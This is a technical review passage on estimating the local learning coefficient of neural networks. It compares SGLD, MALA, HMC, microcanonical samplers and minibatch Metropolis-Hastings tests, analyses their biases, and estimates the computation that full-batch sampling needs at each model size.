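SGLD and MALA should agree up to about a thousand data points and differ by a factor of seven at 100,000. At that size the direction relaxes in about 23 steps, so even a short chain would be enough to detect the difference. Running ULA alongside them would show whether any difference came from the minibatches or from the missing acceptance step.

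### Three minima with known coefficients

A linear model with known learning coefficients can test both minibatch noise and exploration, whereas noisy labels would test only minibatch noise. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, describe such a model that is small enough for any sampler. It computes UVx, where U is a 10 × 2 matrix and V is 2 × 3, so it has 26 weights. The target is a rank-one linear map, and Muta and Imaizumi derive the LLC at three settings of the weights that reproduce it exactly.

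Near each of the three minima, the loss is quadratic in 12 directions, which contribute 6 to the LLC. The rest of the loss behaves like ‖u‖²‖v‖², where u contains nine weights and v contains two. If U has rank two and V has rank one, u is nonzero and v is zero, so the loss is also quadratic in the two directions of v and the LLC is 7. If U has rank one and V has rank two, u is zero and v is nonzero, so the loss is quadratic in the nine directions of u and the LLC is 10.5. If both matrices have rank one, u and v are both zero, and w* lies where the zero-loss sets u = 0 and v = 0 meet. The LLC is again 7, but the last 1 comes from the quartic term ‖u‖²‖v‖² instead of from quadratic directions.

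The table compares these values with calculated estimates for a short Langevin chain and for a fully converged chain. The calculations assume noiseless data with independent, standardised inputs, nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1. The short chain takes 1,000 steps with ε = 5×10⁻⁷.

| Rank of U, rank of V | True LLC | Short Langevin chain | Converged chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1, 2 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
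| 1, 1 | 7 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The short-chain column applies to both MALA and ULA, whose biases at this step size are negligible. Both miss the crossing's contribution because u and v have hardly moved by the end of the run. Their loss traces would look flat after several hundred steps, once the steep directions had converged.

A long HMC run should give the values in the last column. It corrects the estimate at the crossing but makes the correct estimate at the second minimum wrong, because most of the localised posterior lies near a more degenerate part of the valley system. Keeping a converged chain near that minimum would require γ above about 45. Testing only the second minimum would make the short chain look like the better sampler, while testing only the third would suggest the opposite.

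### SGLD on deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues tested SGLD on random DLNs in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. They compared its estimates with a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. For a network with N layers of equal width d that computes a map of rank r, the formula reduces to

λ = rd − r²/2 + (N+1)(d−r)²/(4N),

plus a remainder of at most N/16. SGLD's estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range. They were also accurate when Lau and colleagues first trained the network by stochastic gradient descent and started the chain from the resulting weights, as a researcher would have to do in practice.

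This is the best evidence that SGLD can measure learning coefficients at scale, but it compares different quantities. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima, while Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC at randomly chosen minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula is therefore only a lower bound on the correct answer. For example, in a two-layer network with d × d weight matrices, one invertible and the other of rank d/2, the LLC is 0.5d² and the formula gives 0.47d², so an estimate that matched the formula would be about 6% too low. Lau and colleagues expected the differences between minima to be small but were not certain.

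Failed runs also affect the comparison. Lau and colleagues set the step size once for each size class, and some chains diverged. They report 600 experiments, including failed ones, in their account of computing resources, but their table of settings lists only 545, with 54 in the largest class. If each class started with 100 experiments and the missing ones all failed, nearly half of the largest networks had no usable estimate. The failure rate may be lower, since computing resources also limited the number of experiments. Lau and colleagues note that some of the remaining runs had low MALA acceptance rates, which may indicate poor estimates.

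Chen and colleagues had a related problem in their 18-parameter superposition model, where a badly chosen SGLD step size could make a chain drop from one critical point to a configuration with lower loss. They chose step sizes by hand for groups of critical points so that most chains passed a check, and they reported the spread only across the chains they considered viable. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains.

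### A benchmark of five uncorrected samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland designed a stricter test on DLNs, in which the exact LLC at each starting point is known. They generated "special" minima, which have the smallest possible LLC and lie where many parts of the set of minima intersect, and "generic" minima, which have varied patterns of matrix ranks and are usually less degenerate. Computing the exact LLC at a generic minimum requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so they could include generic minima only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, compared with 100 million for special minima.

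They compared five samplers, all of which use minibatches and have no acceptance step:

- SGLD.
- RMSPropSGLD, which gives each parameter its own step size and makes it smaller where recent gradients have been large.
- AdamSGLD, which also replaces the gradient with a running average.
- SGHMC, which moves with momentum, as HMC does, but uses friction and added noise.
- SGNHT, which resembles SGHMC but adjusts the friction automatically.

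Each chain took 50,000 steps on a million data points, with minibatches of 500 and γ = 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland discarded the first 90% of each chain and used 100 learning problems per class.

Every sampler had a mean error close to zero at some step size, but for SGLD, a significant fraction of runs failed numerically at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked networks by LLC more accurately, which matters for tracking changes during training. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters, and it was narrower at 100 million than at 10 million. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because it fails in an obvious way when the step size is too large.

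A mean error of zero at one step size is weak evidence of accuracy. As the step size increases, the average estimate goes from too low to too high, so it has to pass through the correct value somewhere. The average also excludes runs that fail completely. Accuracy across a wide range of step sizes, as RMSPropSGLD showed, is better evidence.

The ranking changed in the 10,000-parameter class, where SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. SGLD was accurate at generic minima but gave low and more variable estimates at special ones. Larger steps did not help much and caused more failures. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave less variable estimates, but these were systematically too high at generic minima.

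SGLD's pattern matches the short-chain calculation for the 26-weight model, which was accurate at the two smoother minima and too low at the crossing. Finite data can't explain much of the shortfall. A multiplicity above 1 lowers even an exact sampler's estimate, but in networks of at most five layers the effect should be about 0.5 or less, while typical coefficients in this class are in the hundreds. Slow exploration is a more likely cause. The good results of SGHMC and SGNHT, which both use momentum, support this explanation.

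Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates from RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD. One possible cause is that the published pseudocode for both samplers omits a drift term, which the update needs to keep the posterior stationary when the step size depends on the chain's position. Without that term, the chain spends too much time where gradients are large. The loss is usually higher there, so the estimate would be too high. Running RMSPropSGLD with its step sizes frozen after warm-up would test this explanation.

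On attention heads in a four-layer transformer, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves over training and fewer spikes in the loss than SGLD. This suggests that RMSPropSGLD is more stable, but without an exact LLC to compare against, we can't tell whether it is more accurate.

### Adding a corrected sampler to the benchmark

The benchmark has no corrected sampler, but adding one would take little computation. The squared loss of a linear network depends on the data only through averages of products of inputs and outputs. After computing these averages once, one can replace the million data points with d artificial ones, where d is the number of inputs. This changes the loss only by a constant, so the gradients and acceptance probabilities stay the same. In the 10,000-parameter class, d is at most 50, so an exact full-batch gradient would take less computation than SGLD's gradient on a minibatch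 of 500. This shortcut depends on the network being linear and would not work for a transformer.

Running ULA, MALA and HMC on the same networks would separate the possible causes of error:

| Comparison | What changes | Likely cause of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD and ULA | Minibatch or full-batch gradients | Minibatch noise |
| ULA and MALA | The acceptance step | Discretisation error |
| MALA and HMC | The length of each trajectory | Slow exploration |
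| HMC and the exact LLC | Sampling or theory | Finite data, or a chain that leaves the neighbourhood of w* |

MALA, like SGLD, would probably give low estimates at special minima, because it explores no faster. As the step size increased, its estimate should rise towards the correct value without overshooting, then fall when MALA began to reject most proposals. If MALA were accurate at special minima and SGLD were not, slow exploration would not explain SGLD's low estimates. HMC should come closer to the exact LLC, but at generic minima a long run with γ = 1 might give an estimate that is too low, since it could reach nearby minima that are more degenerate.

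The comparison should also use the full-batch loss at w* as its baseline. Hitchcock and Hoogland's formula instead subtracts the loss on a single minibatch at the start of the chain from the average loss. With 50 outputs and label noise of variance σ², this baseline alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 32,000σ², although the LLC in that class is at most 1,250. Their estimates could be accurate only if the label noise was very small or the code used a different baseline. If the label noise was very small, the benchmark also understates the effect of minibatch noise on ordinary data. Repeating the benchmark at several levels of label noise would show how large that effect is.

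### Samplers in studies from 2026

No second direct comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026, and recent studies still use uncorrected samplers. Muta and Imaizumi estimated the LLC only for small networks with ReLU or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), where the exact value is unknown, and did not run a sampler on their 26-weight model. They call their method SGLD, but each batch contained all 1,024 data points, which makes it ULA. Each chain had 2,500 steps of size 3×10⁻⁴, and they discarded the first 750.

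At those settings, ULA overestimates the contribution of a direction by about 1% if the loss has curvature 1 in that direction and by about 12% if it has curvature 10. MALA would have removed this error with almost no extra computation, since each step already used the whole dataset. Accuracy matters here because Muta and Imaizumi were checking a theorem that the rank of the Hessian is at most twice the LLC. Their estimates were roughly consistent with the theorem for GELU networks but did not clearly support it for ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because their loss is not analytic. ULA's upward bias and the downward bias of a short chain both make the comparison harder to interpret.

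*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses plain SGLD, without the preconditioning that did well in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. One set of runs, on strings of brackets, produced 49,588 estimates from minibatches of eight strings. The reported values are averages over whole chains of 160 to 210 updates, including the nominal burn-in.

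These chains are too short for an acceptance step to matter much. For the full model, with a step size of 5×10⁻⁶ and nβ = 1.77, a direction relaxes within 210 updates only if the loss has a curvature above about 1,000. In flatter directions the chain is still spreading out from w*. If w* is a minimum, their combined contribution is approximately

nβ · εT · tr(H)/4,

where T is the number of updates and tr(H) is the sum of the loss curvatures in those directions. An estimate of this kind measures the sharpness of the minimum, multiplied by the length of the run, and may still be useful for comparing checkpoints. MALA with the same settings would measure the same quantity.

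Choosing sampler settings is still difficult in practice. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applied SGLD settings from a GELU network to a network with squared-ReLU units, got an estimate of 157 ± 57, and concluded that the settings did not transfer. Sampling only one block of the network gave 147 ± 2. For a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative, and no setting fixed it. The wide spread of the first estimate shows that it was unreliable, but the small spread of the second doesn't show that it was accurate, because repeated chains can share a bias.

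*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that SGLD with a fixed step size probably has a step-dependent bias, and asks whether anyone can quantify it. The formula for quadratic directions partly answers this, but it does not cover places where valleys cross.

More models with exact coefficients are becoming available for such tests. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) suggests running SGLD at a minimum where the exact LLC is known, but leaves the experiment to future work. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that without known coefficients it is hard to tell whether SGLD has converged, and that tuning it can take a lot of resources. Their algorithm could supply exact coefficients for two-parameter models, where the expected loss under the localised posterior can also be computed by numerical integration. MALA, HMC and SGLD could then be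 checked against both this expected loss, which they are meant to estimate, and the theoretical LLC.

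## At what model size does full-batch sampling stop being feasible?

The computation needed for a full-batch LLC estimate is the product of three numbers: the data processed per gradient, the gradients needed per independent sample, and the independent samples needed. The first two grow with the model and the dataset, while the third shrinks as λ grows. On one modern GPU, a converged estimate looks feasible for a network with about a million parameters and 100,000 data points. Full-batch sampling is much harder for language models because they usually train on each token about once, so a single full-batch gradient takes as much computation as the whole training run.

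### Data per gradient

A full-batch gradient on n data points processes n/m times as much data as a minibatch gradient on m points. This ratio reached 3,125 in Furman and Lau's comparison of MALA with SGLD, and it would have been 2,000 in their larger DLN runs.

Lau and colleagues report that each of those DLN experiments took less than 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. A chain of 50,000 steps made 25 passes over the data. With full-batch gradients it would make 50,000 passes, 2,000 times as many. If time is proportional to the data processed, one estimate would take up to 2,000 × 15 minutes, or 500 hours.

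Counting arithmetic operations shows where that assumption is reasonable. In a dense network, a gradient takes about six operations per weight per data point, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. With 100 million weights, the minibatch chain needs 1.5 × 10^16 operations. If it took the full 15 minutes, the GPU performed 17 trillion operations per second, close to its nominal single-precision limit of 19.5 trillion. That left little spare capacity, so 500 hours is realistic for a full-batch chain at that size. With a million weights, the minibatch chain needs a hundredth of the operations and probably leaves the GPU mostly idle. A full-batch chain would use the idle capacity and take about five hours.

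Sampling time can also grow faster than the dataset. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) timed two full-batch samplers on increasing fractions of a protein dataset. The times fitted a quadratic in the dataset size n almost perfectly, and they attribute this growth to memory-related slowdowns.

A DLN is an exception, because a set of artificial data points, one per network input, can replace the whole dataset. The largest networks in the DLN runs have at most 3,000 inputs, so an exact gradient would process at most six times as much data as a minibatch of 500, and the chain would take at most 90 minutes. The 500-hour figure applies to a nonlinear network of the same size.

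Furman and Lau call full-gradient methods too slow to be feasible at 100 million parameters. At $2 per GPU-hour, an estimate that takes 500 hours costs $1,000. A researcher could pay that for one important estimate, but not for the hundreds needed to follow several networks through training. Splitting the data across many GPUs would make each estimate faster but no cheaper. The steps of a chain can't be split this way, because each one starts where the last one ended.

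### Gradients per independent sample

Under the scaling laws for idealised targets, the number of steps grows as d^(1/3) for MALA and d^(1/4) for HMC, where d is the number of parameters. More data also narrows the valleys of a singular posterior, which requires smaller steps. If both the model and the dataset grow tenfold, starting from 100,000 data points, HMC needs about 5 times as many gradients (1.8 for the larger model × 2.9 for the narrower valleys) and MALA about 18 times as many (2.2 × 8.3). Each gradient also takes 100 times as much arithmetic, so the total arithmetic grows about 500-fold for HMC and 1,800-fold for MALA.

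Measured gradient counts are high even for small networks. Sommer and colleagues ran NUTS on regression networks with a cap of 1,024 gradients per draw, and it almost always used close to that many. A chain of 1,100 draws, including 100 for warm-up, therefore took about 1.1 million gradients. They note that the effective sample size of NUTS on such problems is typically around 10% of the draws, which implies about 10,000 gradients per independent sample. Sampling a network with 5,426 parameters took several hours, and they judged that their larger networks would have taken weeks.

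A calculation for HMC gives a similar number. At the settings of the largest DLN runs (ε = 2×10⁻⁸ and γ = 1), HMC crosses a flat direction in a quarter oscillation, which takes (π/2)/√(εγ) ≈ 11,000 leapfrog steps.

One such trajectory doesn't give an independent value of the loss. In a steep direction, the trajectory oscillates many times and stops at an essentially random point of its cycle. It conserves the energy in that direction, and drawing a new momentum replaces only the kinetic energy, which is half of the total on average. If the trajectory lengths vary at random, the losses at successive draws therefore have a correlation of about ½, and three draws give as much information as one independent draw. A chain that starts at w* reaches half of its equilibrium excess loss after one trajectory, three quarters after two and 99% after seven. The equivalent of ten independent samples therefore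 takes about 30 trajectories after burn-in, or nearly 40 including burn-in.

For the 100-million-parameter network, 40 trajectories require about 440,000 gradients, which would take six months on one A100 at 36 seconds per full-batch gradient. MALA would need 100 million steps for a single relaxation time, which would take 114 years. Both figures assume that the SGLD step size remains usable and that the valleys are straight.

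A narrower prior reduces computation but also suppresses weakly curved directions. Setting γ = 1,000 confines HMC to about the region that the 50,000-step SGLD chain covers and shortens each trajectory to 350 steps. Forty trajectories then take about 140 hours, compared with 500 hours for a 50,000-step MALA chain.

Gradient-based sampling isn't always worth the extra computation. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (Rinkens, Silva et al., 2026) compared NUTS with two gradient-free samplers on two physical models. NUTS was worth the extra computation for viscous flow, but not for heat conduction, where each model evaluation took more computation. Gradients are more likely to be worthwhile for neural networks, because backpropagation computes all d derivatives with about twice the computation of the forward pass.

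### How many samples are enough?

The number of samples needed depends on how much the loss varies between posterior draws. Where the volume law holds with multiplicity 1, the volume of parameters with excess loss near u is proportional to u^(λ−1), and the tempered posterior weights them by exp(−nβu). The scaled excess loss nβu therefore has the same gamma distribution as in the one-dimensional case, with mean and variance both equal to λ. Estimating λ from one draw gives a relative standard error of 1/√λ, and averaging N independent draws reduces it to 1/√(Nλ).

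| λ | Relative error of one sample | Independent samples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 20,000 |
| 8 | 35% | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 10 |
| 444,000 | 0.15% | 1 |

The last two values are realistic for networks of moderate size. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates on the order of 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Aoyagi's formula gives about 444,000 for a DLN with ten layers of width 1,000 that computes a map of rank 500.

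Unlike sampling error, relative bias doesn't shrink as λ grows. If the step size makes every steep direction contribute 5% too much, the estimate is 5% too high whether λ is 8 or 444,000. If the chain stops when the excess loss has reached 80% of its equilibrium value, the estimate is 20% too low. At λ = 1,000, ten independent samples reduce the sampling error to 1%, not far above the roughly 0.6% error from the randomness of a million-point dataset. After that, a longer burn-in or smaller steps are a better use of extra computation than more samples.

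### Full-batch HMC on 512 TPUs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) describe the largest published full-batch sampling effort in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used HMC to sample the posteriors of ResNet-20, an image classifier, and a text classifier that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. They divided each dataset among 512 TPUv3 devices (Google's machine-learning chips). With 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, each device processed 80 images per gradient.

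"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" sets the trajectory length by the quarter-oscillation rule, using the prior's standard deviation. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, each trajectory on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour. Three chains of 290 trajectories each made a total of 61 million passes over the data, whereas stochastic gradient descent trained the same network in 500. On IMDB movie reviews, each trajectory took 24,836 steps and 105 seconds, and three chains of 450 trajectories each made a total of 34 million passes.

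Larger steps would not have saved much computation. In a test on CIFAR-10, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at a step size of 10⁻⁵ to 46% at 5×10⁻⁵ and 22% at 10⁻⁴.

Even this computation did not explore the weights completely. Izmailov and colleagues found that R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but very large for some individual weights. The low values for predictions are partly reassuring for LLC estimation, since the loss depends on the weights only through the predictions, but the paper does not report R-hat for the loss itself.

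They also compared HMC with methods that need less compute, including SGLD. On CIFAR-10, SGLD's accuracy was 89.3% and HMC's was 89.6%. SGLD and HMC chose the same class for 91.5% of test images, slightly below the 94.0% on which one HMC chain agreed with the other two. These results don't show how well SGLD would estimate λ, because that estimate depends on much smaller differences in loss.

In a side experiment, they ran the IMDB model at several temperatures, including 1/β = 10. This is close to the temperature Watanabe's estimator uses, 1/β = log n, which is 10.1 for the standard training set of 25,000 reviews. Their method also tempers the prior, but this only widens a Gaussian prior. The average loss in the 1/β = 10 run could give a rough estimate of a global learning coefficient, although the chain had only 40 samples after burn-in. The run used steps five times longer than at β =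 1 and had acceptance rates close to 100%, so LLC estimation can use longer steps than ordinary Bayesian inference.

These figures give a rough running time for ResNet18, a larger image classifier with 11 million parameters. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments averaged 88 minutes on one GPU, including training and usually 20 to 40 LLC estimates. Their settings imply that one pass over the 50,000 training images would take about 1.5 seconds. A 3,000-step MALA chain, the same length as their SGLD chains, would take about 75 minutes, compared with about three for SGLD. This would be practical for selected checkpoints.

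A converged chain would take much longer. If HMC could use a step size of 4×10⁻⁵ on ResNet18, each trajectory would need about 40,000 steps with γ = 1, and 40 trajectories would take almost a month. At this size, the amount of data per gradient is manageable, but the number of gradients makes the estimate slow to compute.

### Microcanonical samplers

Most recent work on sampling neural networks tries to reduce the number of gradients. Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo does so by moving at constant speed. Its velocity u is a vector of length 1, and in continuous time it follows

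dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) ( −∇U(w)/(d − 1) dt + η dB ),

where U is the negative log posterior, B is Brownian motion and η sets the amount of noise. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of any change that points along u. The gradient and the noise can therefore turn the path but can't speed it up or slow it down. In exact continuous time, the posterior is stationary for any η, including zero.

With finite steps, the sampler has a discretisation error, as ULA does. An acceptance step could remove this error, but MILE, which Sommer and colleagues proposed in 2025, omits that step, mainly because it would force the sampler to take smaller steps in larger models. The acceptance rate can also collapse when a chain starts far from equilibrium. Without an acceptance step, the discretisation error falls quickly as the step size decreases and soon becomes smaller than the other errors.

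MILE trains several networks and then starts one chain from each. A chain takes 60,000 steps with two full-batch gradients each, or 120,000 gradients, about a ninth of what NUTS used. In the timing tests, MILE was seven to nine times faster than NUTS, and its predictions were at least as good. Sommer and colleagues used it on networks with up to 106,190 parameters.

LLC estimation would probably need smaller steps than MILE uses. During warm-up, MILE adjusts the step size until the variance of the energy error per parameter reaches a target, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An uncorrected Langevin step with an energy variance of 0.1 in every direction would inflate the LLC estimate by about 40%. The relation between energy variance and LLC error is different for the microcanonical integrator, but a tolerance that is good enough for predictions may still be too loose for estimating λ.

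Beyond about 100,000 parameters, the same line of work moves to minibatches. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe full-batch gradients as computationally infeasible for large-scale problems and expect an ordinary acceptance step to reject nearly everything in large networks. Their sampler instead rejects any step whose energy error is unusually large compared with recent steps. This prevents chains from diverging but doesn't make the posterior stationary. Using NVIDIA A100 and RTX 6000 GPUs, they ran it on a language model with 10.8 million parameters, ResNet-18 and an image transformer with 22 million parameters.

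Their tests on simple targets show how much gradient noise can reduce accuracy. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths, they added strong correlated noise to the gradients and measured the error in each sampler's second moments. These errors convert to a relative error in the variance, and so in a quadratic direction's contribution to the LLC, of roughly 60% for SGLD and 33% for a microcanonical sampler that rescales the gradients to even out the noise. The full-batch microcanonical sampler, run without added noise, had an error of about 1.4%. The noise in this test was larger than the gradient itself, so these errors are not typical of every network.

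Small datasets avoid the problem. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, used Langevin Monte Carlo to test a theory on networks with up to about ten hidden layers of 200 units and around a thousand training examples. With ten hidden layers, there are 360,000 weights between the hidden layers alone. A full batch of a thousand examples is no bigger than many minibatches, so the dataset size doesn't rule out an acceptance step. Exploration is still difficult. In networks with more than about five hidden layers, they report metastability, in which chains linger in one part of the posterior.

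### Cutting the dataset

Treating a fixed subset of the data as the whole dataset can make full-batch sampling feasible. MALA and HMC still sample exactly from the resulting posterior, but it differs from the full-data posterior by an amount that depends on the choice of β.

For a subset of n′ points, one can set β = 1/log n′ or raise β to keep nβ at its original value. Keeping nβ should let the samples reach the same level of loss as before, but it also makes the sampler fit the random noise in the subset. In a regular model that fits the true distribution, an estimate at the population minimum averages 1 − β times the correct value. The table gives this factor for subsets of a million data points.

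| Subset size n′ | With β = 1/log n′ | With nβ kept at 72,382 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | −6.2 |

Lowering nβ along with the dataset size is much safer, but the samples then reflect the loss geometry at a coarser scale. With 10,000 data points, the samples' losses are typically 67 times further above the minimum than with a million. A direction that is quadratic near w* and quartic further out may then affect the estimate as if it were quartic throughout. This matters less for comparing checkpoints of one network than for measuring λ, if every checkpoint uses the same subset.

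A small subset also limits how large the estimate can be. With squared loss and an exact fit, each data point creates at most one steep direction per output. A network with one output and a subset of 1,000 points therefore has at most 1,000 steep directions, which contribute at most 500 to the estimate. If the LLC on the full dataset is 5,000, the estimate from the subset will leave out most of it.

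For language models, the saving can be large enough to justify these changes. Lau and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters on about five billion tokens. One gradient on all that text would take about 1.7 hours on an A100, based on the operation count for dense networks, so 200 steps would take two weeks. The same 200 steps on a fixed subset of ten million tokens would take about 40 minutes.

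### Sampling only some of the weights

A researcher can also hold most weights at their trained values and sample the rest, but this saves less computation than one might expect. For the last layer, a program can compute the layer's inputs once and store them, so each later gradient takes little computation. For an early layer, every gradient still requires a forward and backward pass through all the later layers, on all the data. The number of steps also falls slowly, since under the d^(1/4) law, sampling 1% of the weights allows steps only about three times longer.

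The estimate then describes a slice through the loss landscape, and the coefficients of separate slices don't add up to the LLC. Take the loss (ab − 1)² at a = b = 1, where the LLC is ½. Sampling a or b alone gives ½, for a total of 1. The sum includes the same constraint twice, because a change in a can compensate for a change in b only if both can move. For the loss x²y² at x = y = 0, the sum is too small. Fixing either variable at zero makes the loss constant in the other, so both coefficients are 0, but the LLC of the whole model is ½.

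Such partial estimates can still be useful for comparing the same layer at different times in training. Sommer and colleagues note that researchers often use elliptical slice sampling, a gradient-free method, in two or three dimensions. Sampling such a small subspace reveals little about the network as a whole. In a regular two-dimensional slice, for example, the coefficient is 1 whatever the LLC of the full network is.

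### Feasibility by size

The table below combines the published runs with a calculation for HMC. The calculation assumes 400,000 full-batch gradients, enough for about 40 trajectories of 10,000 steps, on one A100 performing 17 trillion operations per second. It applies to dense networks, and to transformers if n counts tokens. Convolutional networks take longer because they reuse each weight at many positions in an image. Small networks also take longer than calculated because they can't use a GPU's full capacity.

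| Parameters | Data points | Calculated time | Full-batch sampling so far | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 | Minutes | Routine with NUTS | Moving between regions, and the many samples that a small λ requires |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Minutes | Routine with MALA, minutes to hours with NUTS | Gradients per sample |
| 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Up to half an hour | Costly: HMC on 512 TPUs, or microcanonical sampling without an acceptance step | Gradients per sample |
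| 1 million | 100,000 | 4 hours | Apparently not attempted for the LLC | Gradients per sample |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 40 hours | Apparently not attempted for the LLC | Gradients per sample |
| 100 million | 1 million | 170 days | Apparently not attempted | Data per gradient |
| 1 billion | 1 billion tokens | 4,600 years | Apparently not attempted | Data per gradient |

More devices help most in the last two rows, where the main problem is the amount of data per gradient. But the gradients must still be computed one after another. At the speed of the CIFAR-10 runs (0.05 seconds per gradient on 512 devices), 400,000 gradients take about 5.6 hours.

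Very large datasets also make rounding error a problem in the acceptance step. With a billion tokens and an average loss of 3, nβL_n is about 145 million. Near that value, consecutive single-precision numbers are 16 apart, while the acceptance step depends on energy differences of about 1. The program would have to sum the losses in double precision and keep the rounding errors in the individual losses small enough that their total doesn't change whether a proposal is accepted.

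## Can the acceptance test work on minibatches?

A minibatch acceptance test would remove the main computational burden of MALA and HMC, but noise in the minibatch losses makes the simplest version of the test incorrect. The known fixes require small steps, large batches or occasional passes over all the data. Using the acceptance probability only as a warning is less demanding. Lau and colleagues compute it along SGLD runs without rejecting any proposals, and use its average to choose the step size.

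### Noise in the acceptance ratio

To decide on a move from w to w′, MALA needs the value of nβ(L_n(w′) − L_n(w)). Suppose a program estimates it from a random minibatch of m data points, using the same points at w and w′. The estimate is unbiased, and its standard deviation is

σ = nβ · s · √(1/m − 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation, across data points, of the change in loss. The acceptance rule exponentiates the estimate, so σ must be small compared with 1.

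For a model with 1,000 steep directions of equal curvature, a million data points and noisy labels, full-batch MALA accepts about 90% of its proposals at εa = 0.1, where ε is the step size and a is the curvature of the negative log posterior. If the model can represent the true distribution, a typical move has s² = 1,000 × 0.1/(nβ), and with minibatches of 500, σ is about 120. The step's energy error, which the test is supposed to detect, is typically about 0.25.

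First, the noise makes the exponential of the estimate too large on average, by a factor of exp(σ²/2) if the noise is Gaussian (1.65 at σ = 1). Capping the ratio at 1 changes the bias but does not remove it. Second, the noise weakens the test's selection for low loss. If two points have U values that differ by 1, with a symmetric proposal between them, the point with higher U should have e^(−1) = 0.37 times the probability of the other. The table gives its relative weight under a noisy test.

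| Data points in the test | σ | Relative weight (correct: 0.37) | MALA's acceptance rate after subtracting σ²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 120 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.000000004 |
| 500,000 | 2.7 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 880,000 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 999,000 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.9 |

With 500 data points, the test accepts or rejects almost at random. The last column shows a possible correction, which subtracts σ²/2 from the estimated log ratio. This restores detailed balance exactly if the noise is Gaussian and its variance is known, but the sampler then rejects nearly every proposal unless the test uses most of the data.

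### Approximate tests

The amount of data used can also depend on how hard the decision is. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (Korattikara, Chen and Welling, 2013) treats acceptance as a hypothesis test. The sampler first draws its uniform random number, which fixes a threshold for the average log-likelihood ratio per data point. It then estimates that average from a subset and adds data until the test shows with enough confidence which side of the threshold the average is on. The procedure always ends, because using all n points gives the exact answer.

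*Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) explains why the acceptance test can work on a subset of the data. The likelihood ratio compares the same data point at two nearby parameters, so it should vary less across the data than the log-likelihood does. In the example with 1,000 directions, however, it still varies too much for a small subset to be enough. If the log ratio is 1 away from the threshold and the test requires a gap of two standard errors, the test needs 97% of the data.

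*On Markov chain Monte Carlo methods for tall data* (Bardenet, Doucet and Holmes, 2015) reviews such tests and improves one of them by adding proxies, which are quick-to-compute approximations to each data point's log-likelihood. The sum of the proxies over all the data is known, so the sampler needs the subset only to estimate the remainder. In LLC estimation, a linear approximation around w* is a natural proxy. For linear regression with 1,000 inputs, it would reduce σ from 120 to about 14, and about 91,000 data points would be enough for σ = 1.

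Good proxies depend on the posterior being close to a Gaussian around one mode, and this approximation fails in singular models. A linear approximation made at w* becomes less accurate as the chain drifts along a valley.

Seita, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *An Efficient Minibatch Acceptance Test for Metropolis-Hastings*, use the noise instead. They replace the usual rule with Barker's, which accepts with probability r/(1 + r), where r is the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. This is equivalent to adding a random number from the logistic distribution to log r and accepting if the sum is positive. Minibatch noise can supply part of this random number, and a correction variable supplies the rest. The logistic distribution has a standard deviation of only 1.8, so the minibatch noise must have a smaller one.

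Seita and colleagues keep the noise low by adjusting the step size or the temperature, and report speedups of several orders of magnitude over earlier tests. LLC estimation fixes the temperature at β = 1/log n, so only the step size can be adjusted. In the example, ε must be about 14,500 times smaller to reach σ = 1 with minibatches of 500. Each step uses 2,000 times less data than a full-batch step, so the chain processes about seven times as much data as MALA to cover the same simulated time. Barker's rule also rejects half of all neutral moves, which roughly doubles the data required. Changing the minibatch size does not help, because the permitted step size is proportional to it.

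### Exact tests

Approximate tests also lack a general guarantee. Zhang, Cooper and De Sa (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Exact Minibatch Metropolis-Hastings*, proved that for any inexact test in a broad class, some target and proposal make the stationary distribution arbitrarily far from the target. Their construction is a random walk along a line of states that are equally likely under the target. If the errors make moves 2% more frequent in one direction than in the other, then after 200 states the probability is wrong by a factor of 1.02^200, or about 52. In their experiments on such a line, two published tests gave badly distorted distributions, and the error grew with the number of states.

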